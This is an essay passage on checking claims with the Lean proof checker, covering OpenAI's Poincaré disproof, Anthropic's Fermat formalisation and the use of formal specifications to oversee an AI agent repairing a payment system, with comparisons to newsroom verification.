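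Readers also have to keep track of which claim the proof checker Lean accepted in OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. The conjecture is, roughly, that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers add the claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains.

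Comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim can take a few minutes or be a project in itself. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician it asked to look at them ran out of computer memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. For ordinary papers, checking has become much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results.

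The method suits AI oversight wherever someone can state exactly what the output must do. For the agent repairing a payment system, a useful requirement might be that refunds never total more than the original payment. A checked proof of this would cover untested cases. The engineer would still have to notice if the requirement left out currency conversion.

Newsrooms can't prove that a photograph is authentic, but they can ask for evidence that a stranger could check. A reader can repeat a calculation based on a shadow's length, compare a file's hash or match a church tower to a satellite image without trusting the journalist. An arbitrator deciding whether a builder's delay was reasonable can't ask for equivalent evidence, because the parties disagree about what "reasonable" requires.
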